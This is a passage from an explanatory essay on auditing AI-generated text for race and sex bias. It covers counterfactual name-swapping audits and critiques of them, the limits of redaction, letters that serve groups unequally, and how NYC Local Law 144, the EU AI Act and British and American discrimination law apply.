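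The best remedy is to audit the product itself, with realistic profiles and documents. Where that is too slow, Harvey and colleagues recommend checking an imitation of the product against a small manual audit of the real one. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 requests every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, the 700 summaries needed to detect a ten-point gap would take about 14 hours. Legal limits may be a bigger obstacle than time, because a provider's terms of service may restrict automated use of its website.

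### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

Gaebler and colleagues had to change more than names to prepare their job applications for swapping. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have revealed the applicant's group. They also removed references to husbands, wives and parenthood. These changes made the applications comparable but removed some of the facts through which race and sex shape a career.

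Some scholars think this difficulty undermines the idea of changing only race. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), argues that race is a position in a society rather than a separate ingredient in a person, and that it affects what a person's school, neighbourhood and job mean to other people. On this view, an audit can't change a person's race and hold everything else constant, because keeping the same school, neighbourhood and job changes what they mean, while altering them to preserve their meaning makes the two people different on paper.

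Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Such a diagram, like the one behind the formal definition of counterfactual fairness, shows sex and its effects as separate items joined by arrows. It relies on modularity, the assumption that each arrow can change while the rest stay as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. For example, if nobody expected women to look after children, being a woman would mean something different.

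A model that treats two texts identically when they differ only in a person's gender is not obviously fairer than one that treats them differently. For example, a care record might say "Mrs Smith no longer cooks", and its counterfactual version "Mr Smith no longer cooks". If she has made every meal for sixty years and he has rarely cooked, the sentence may be a sign of serious decline in her case but not in his. A reader who knows how that generation usually divided housework could reasonably interpret the two sentences differently.

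The usual reply is that an audit tests how a system responds to a signal, so the auditor does not need to imagine Mr Smith as a woman. The auditor can change "Mr" to "Mrs", and if the summaries then differ by more than the noise floor, the change caused the difference. This answers the objection that the comparison is impossible, but it does not establish that the difference is unfair. That requires an argument about what the signal means in that document and whether acting on it wrongs anyone. The argument is easy for a salary target, because the job is the same, but harder for the sentence about cooking.

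Passing an audit shows only that the system did not respond to the signals the auditor changed. Gaebler and colleagues describe a system that deletes names and pronouns before it rates applicants. It would pass any audit that swapped names, but it could still penalise a group through the remaining text. They found that models could accurately infer applicants' demographics from applications redacted this way, and that redaction made little difference to the gaps between groups in how often they were rated highly.

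### When the same text serves people unequally

Suppose a hospital uses a model to write to its patients, and every letter tells them to confirm their appointment by telephone. Swapping "deaf" for "hearing" in a patient's file doesn't change the letter, so the audit finds equal treatment. But a deaf patient who cannot use the telephone may still lose the appointment.

Deng and colleagues offer some evidence that high-quality output is not always useful. They scored 20 models separately on how well they did the task and how well they met the needs their simulated users expressed, and strong performance on the task did not guarantee that a model met those needs. But they scored a need only after the user had mentioned it. A letter often has to meet needs that nobody mentions in the request, so an auditor should give the finished letter to people from each group and see whether they can follow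 its instructions. For the hospital, the auditor would measure what share of deaf patients and what share of hearing patients manage to confirm.

### What the law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, but mainly for scoring tasks. Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* quotes the law as covering hiring and promotion tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The law has applied since 5 July 2023, and a tool must have been audited within the year before an employer uses it, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cites it as the city's law on such tools.

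Local Law 144 requires audits to report the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 or less is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on any ratio. A prose summary has no selection rate, so if a tool gives a recruiter both a summary and a score, the audit will cover the score. A tool that provides only a neutral summary is probably outside the law, though a summary that ends "I would interview this candidate" looks more like a recommendation. Gaebler and colleagues note that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and that only 19 audits appeared in its first six months.

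The European Union's AI Act counts content among the outputs of an AI system, and it classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, regardless of whether they produce numbers or prose. High-risk purposes include evaluating job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not prescribe a test for the text these systems write.

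Systems that only prepare material for a human assessment are exempt, unless they profile people. It is debatable whether this exemption would cover a tool that summarises care records, since the summary prepares for a decision but also evaluates somebody's health. A general chatbot that helps a user write their own pay letter would not normally be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

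Anti-discrimination law already applies, and it generally concerns how an organisation treats people, whatever form the output takes. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits giving someone, because of a protected characteristic, a worse service than the public usually gets. In principle, that could cover a council whose summaries play down women's needs, or a chatbot company whose letters ask for less money on women's behalf. The Act also restricts practices that apply to everyone but put a group at a disadvantage without good reason, and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so it could cover the hospital's letters too.

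American federal law is more fragmented. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, including those that use a model to write performance reviews, but not a company whose chatbot advises a customer about pay. The federal law on access to hotels, restaurants and similar businesses does not prohibit sex discrimination. Lending law does regulate text directly, because a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, either in the refusal or on request. Title VII also allows claims about neutral practices that affect groups unequally. An executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for federal agencies, but individuals can still bring them.

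A person who claims direct discrimination usually has to show that someone comparable was, or would have been, treated better, which they cannot do if they have seen only their own letter. A counterfactual audit could supply the comparison if the court accepted its choice of cue and its measure of harm. But the audit would be evidence of how the system usually treats a group, and the claimant would still have to connect that pattern to their letter.
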